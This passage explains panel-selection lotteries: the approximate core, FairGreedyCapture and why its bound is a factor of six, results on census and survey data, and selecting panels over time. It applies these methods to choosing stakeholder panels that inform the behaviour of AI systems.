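In this model, a panel is in the core if no group could use its share of the seats to choose representatives who are closer to every member of the group. Becker and colleagues' 2026 proof that some panel is always in the core applies to approval ballots. When representation is measured by distance, there may be no such panel, so Ebadian and Micha measure how close a panel comes to the core. A panel is in the 6-approximate core if no group could use its share of the seats to reduce every member's distance to their representatives by more than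 a factor of six. However large a factor is allowed, a simple random draw can produce a panel outside the approximate core, because it may leave out a large group of identical people.

FairGreedyCapture gives each person a $k/n$ share of probability and grows a circle around each person, all at the same speed. Once the shares in a circle total 1, the procedure sets them aside as a group. It repeats this until there are $k$ groups. The lottery then draws one person from each group, without drawing anyone twice.

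If everyone in each camp of the running example were at the same point, camp A would form two groups, and camps B and C one each. The remaining half-groups from A and B would form the fifth. The panel would have either three A members, one B and one C, or two A, two B and one C, with equal probability. These are the same odds as in the lottery based on ballots, but here every stakeholder also has the same 5% chance of serving.

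The factor of six comes from adding up distances. Suppose $n/k$ people would all prefer the same outsider, and the one farthest from the outsider, Ana, is at a distance $r$. All of them are within $2r$ of Ana, and their selection probabilities add up to 1, so by the time the circles reach a radius of $2r$, the procedure must have put at least one of them, Ben, into a group. The panel member drawn from Ben's group is inside the same circle as Ben, so at most $4r$ from him and $6r$ from Ana. That panel member is therefore at most six times as far from Ana as the outsider is. Ebadian and Micha prove a similar bound when people want several representatives nearby, and show that no method that gives everyone an equal chance of selection can guarantee a factor below two.

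The results on real data were much better than the bound. Panels of 40 drawn from US census records and a British social survey had factors below 1.6 and 1.25. In the census data, about 8.3% of people had identical records, enough for three of the 40 seats, but 36% of the time a simple random draw gave them fewer.

Both tests computed distances from randomly weighted survey answers, so they don't show which distances would reflect how people want an AI system to behave. In the example with five regions, if the developer measured distance by region and gender and gave region more weight, the procedure would make each region a group and draw one person from it. The panel would then miss camp C 33% of the time, as it did with demographic quotas. If the distances came from stakeholders' answers to political questions, and people in the same camp answered alike, every panel would include someone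 from camp C, but the developer would need those answers from everyone in the draw. If only some people volunteer, Ebadian and Micha suggest turning the groups into extra quotas and using an algorithm such as LEXIMIN.

A single panel of five still has no room for many small groups. A developer that convenes a new panel for each model could represent them in turn. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives the example of a population split into groups of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. On each panel of four, the first group gets two seats, the second gets one, and the two smallest take turns in the fourth.

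When several panels of equal size are needed, FairGreedyCapture first draws enough people to fill them all. These people are then sorted into clusters of similar members, each with as many people as there are panels, and one person from each cluster goes to each panel. Everyone in the population has a chance of $k/n$ of serving on any given panel. For every group large enough for a seat, the combined panels include someone whose distance from the group is at most six times the greatest distance between its members. For each separate panel the factor is 26, which is a weak guarantee unless the groups are very close-knit.

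Four panels of five would have 20 seats, so a group of five stakeholders could claim one seat. If the five people whose legal status is in dispute gave identical answers, at least one of the four panels would include someone with exactly those answers. That panel might be the last, after three models had already been released. Kalaycı and Micha can also guarantee representation at every stage, but if each panel must be representative too, the factor in their proof grows exponentially with the number of panels. It is still unknown whether a constant factor is possible.
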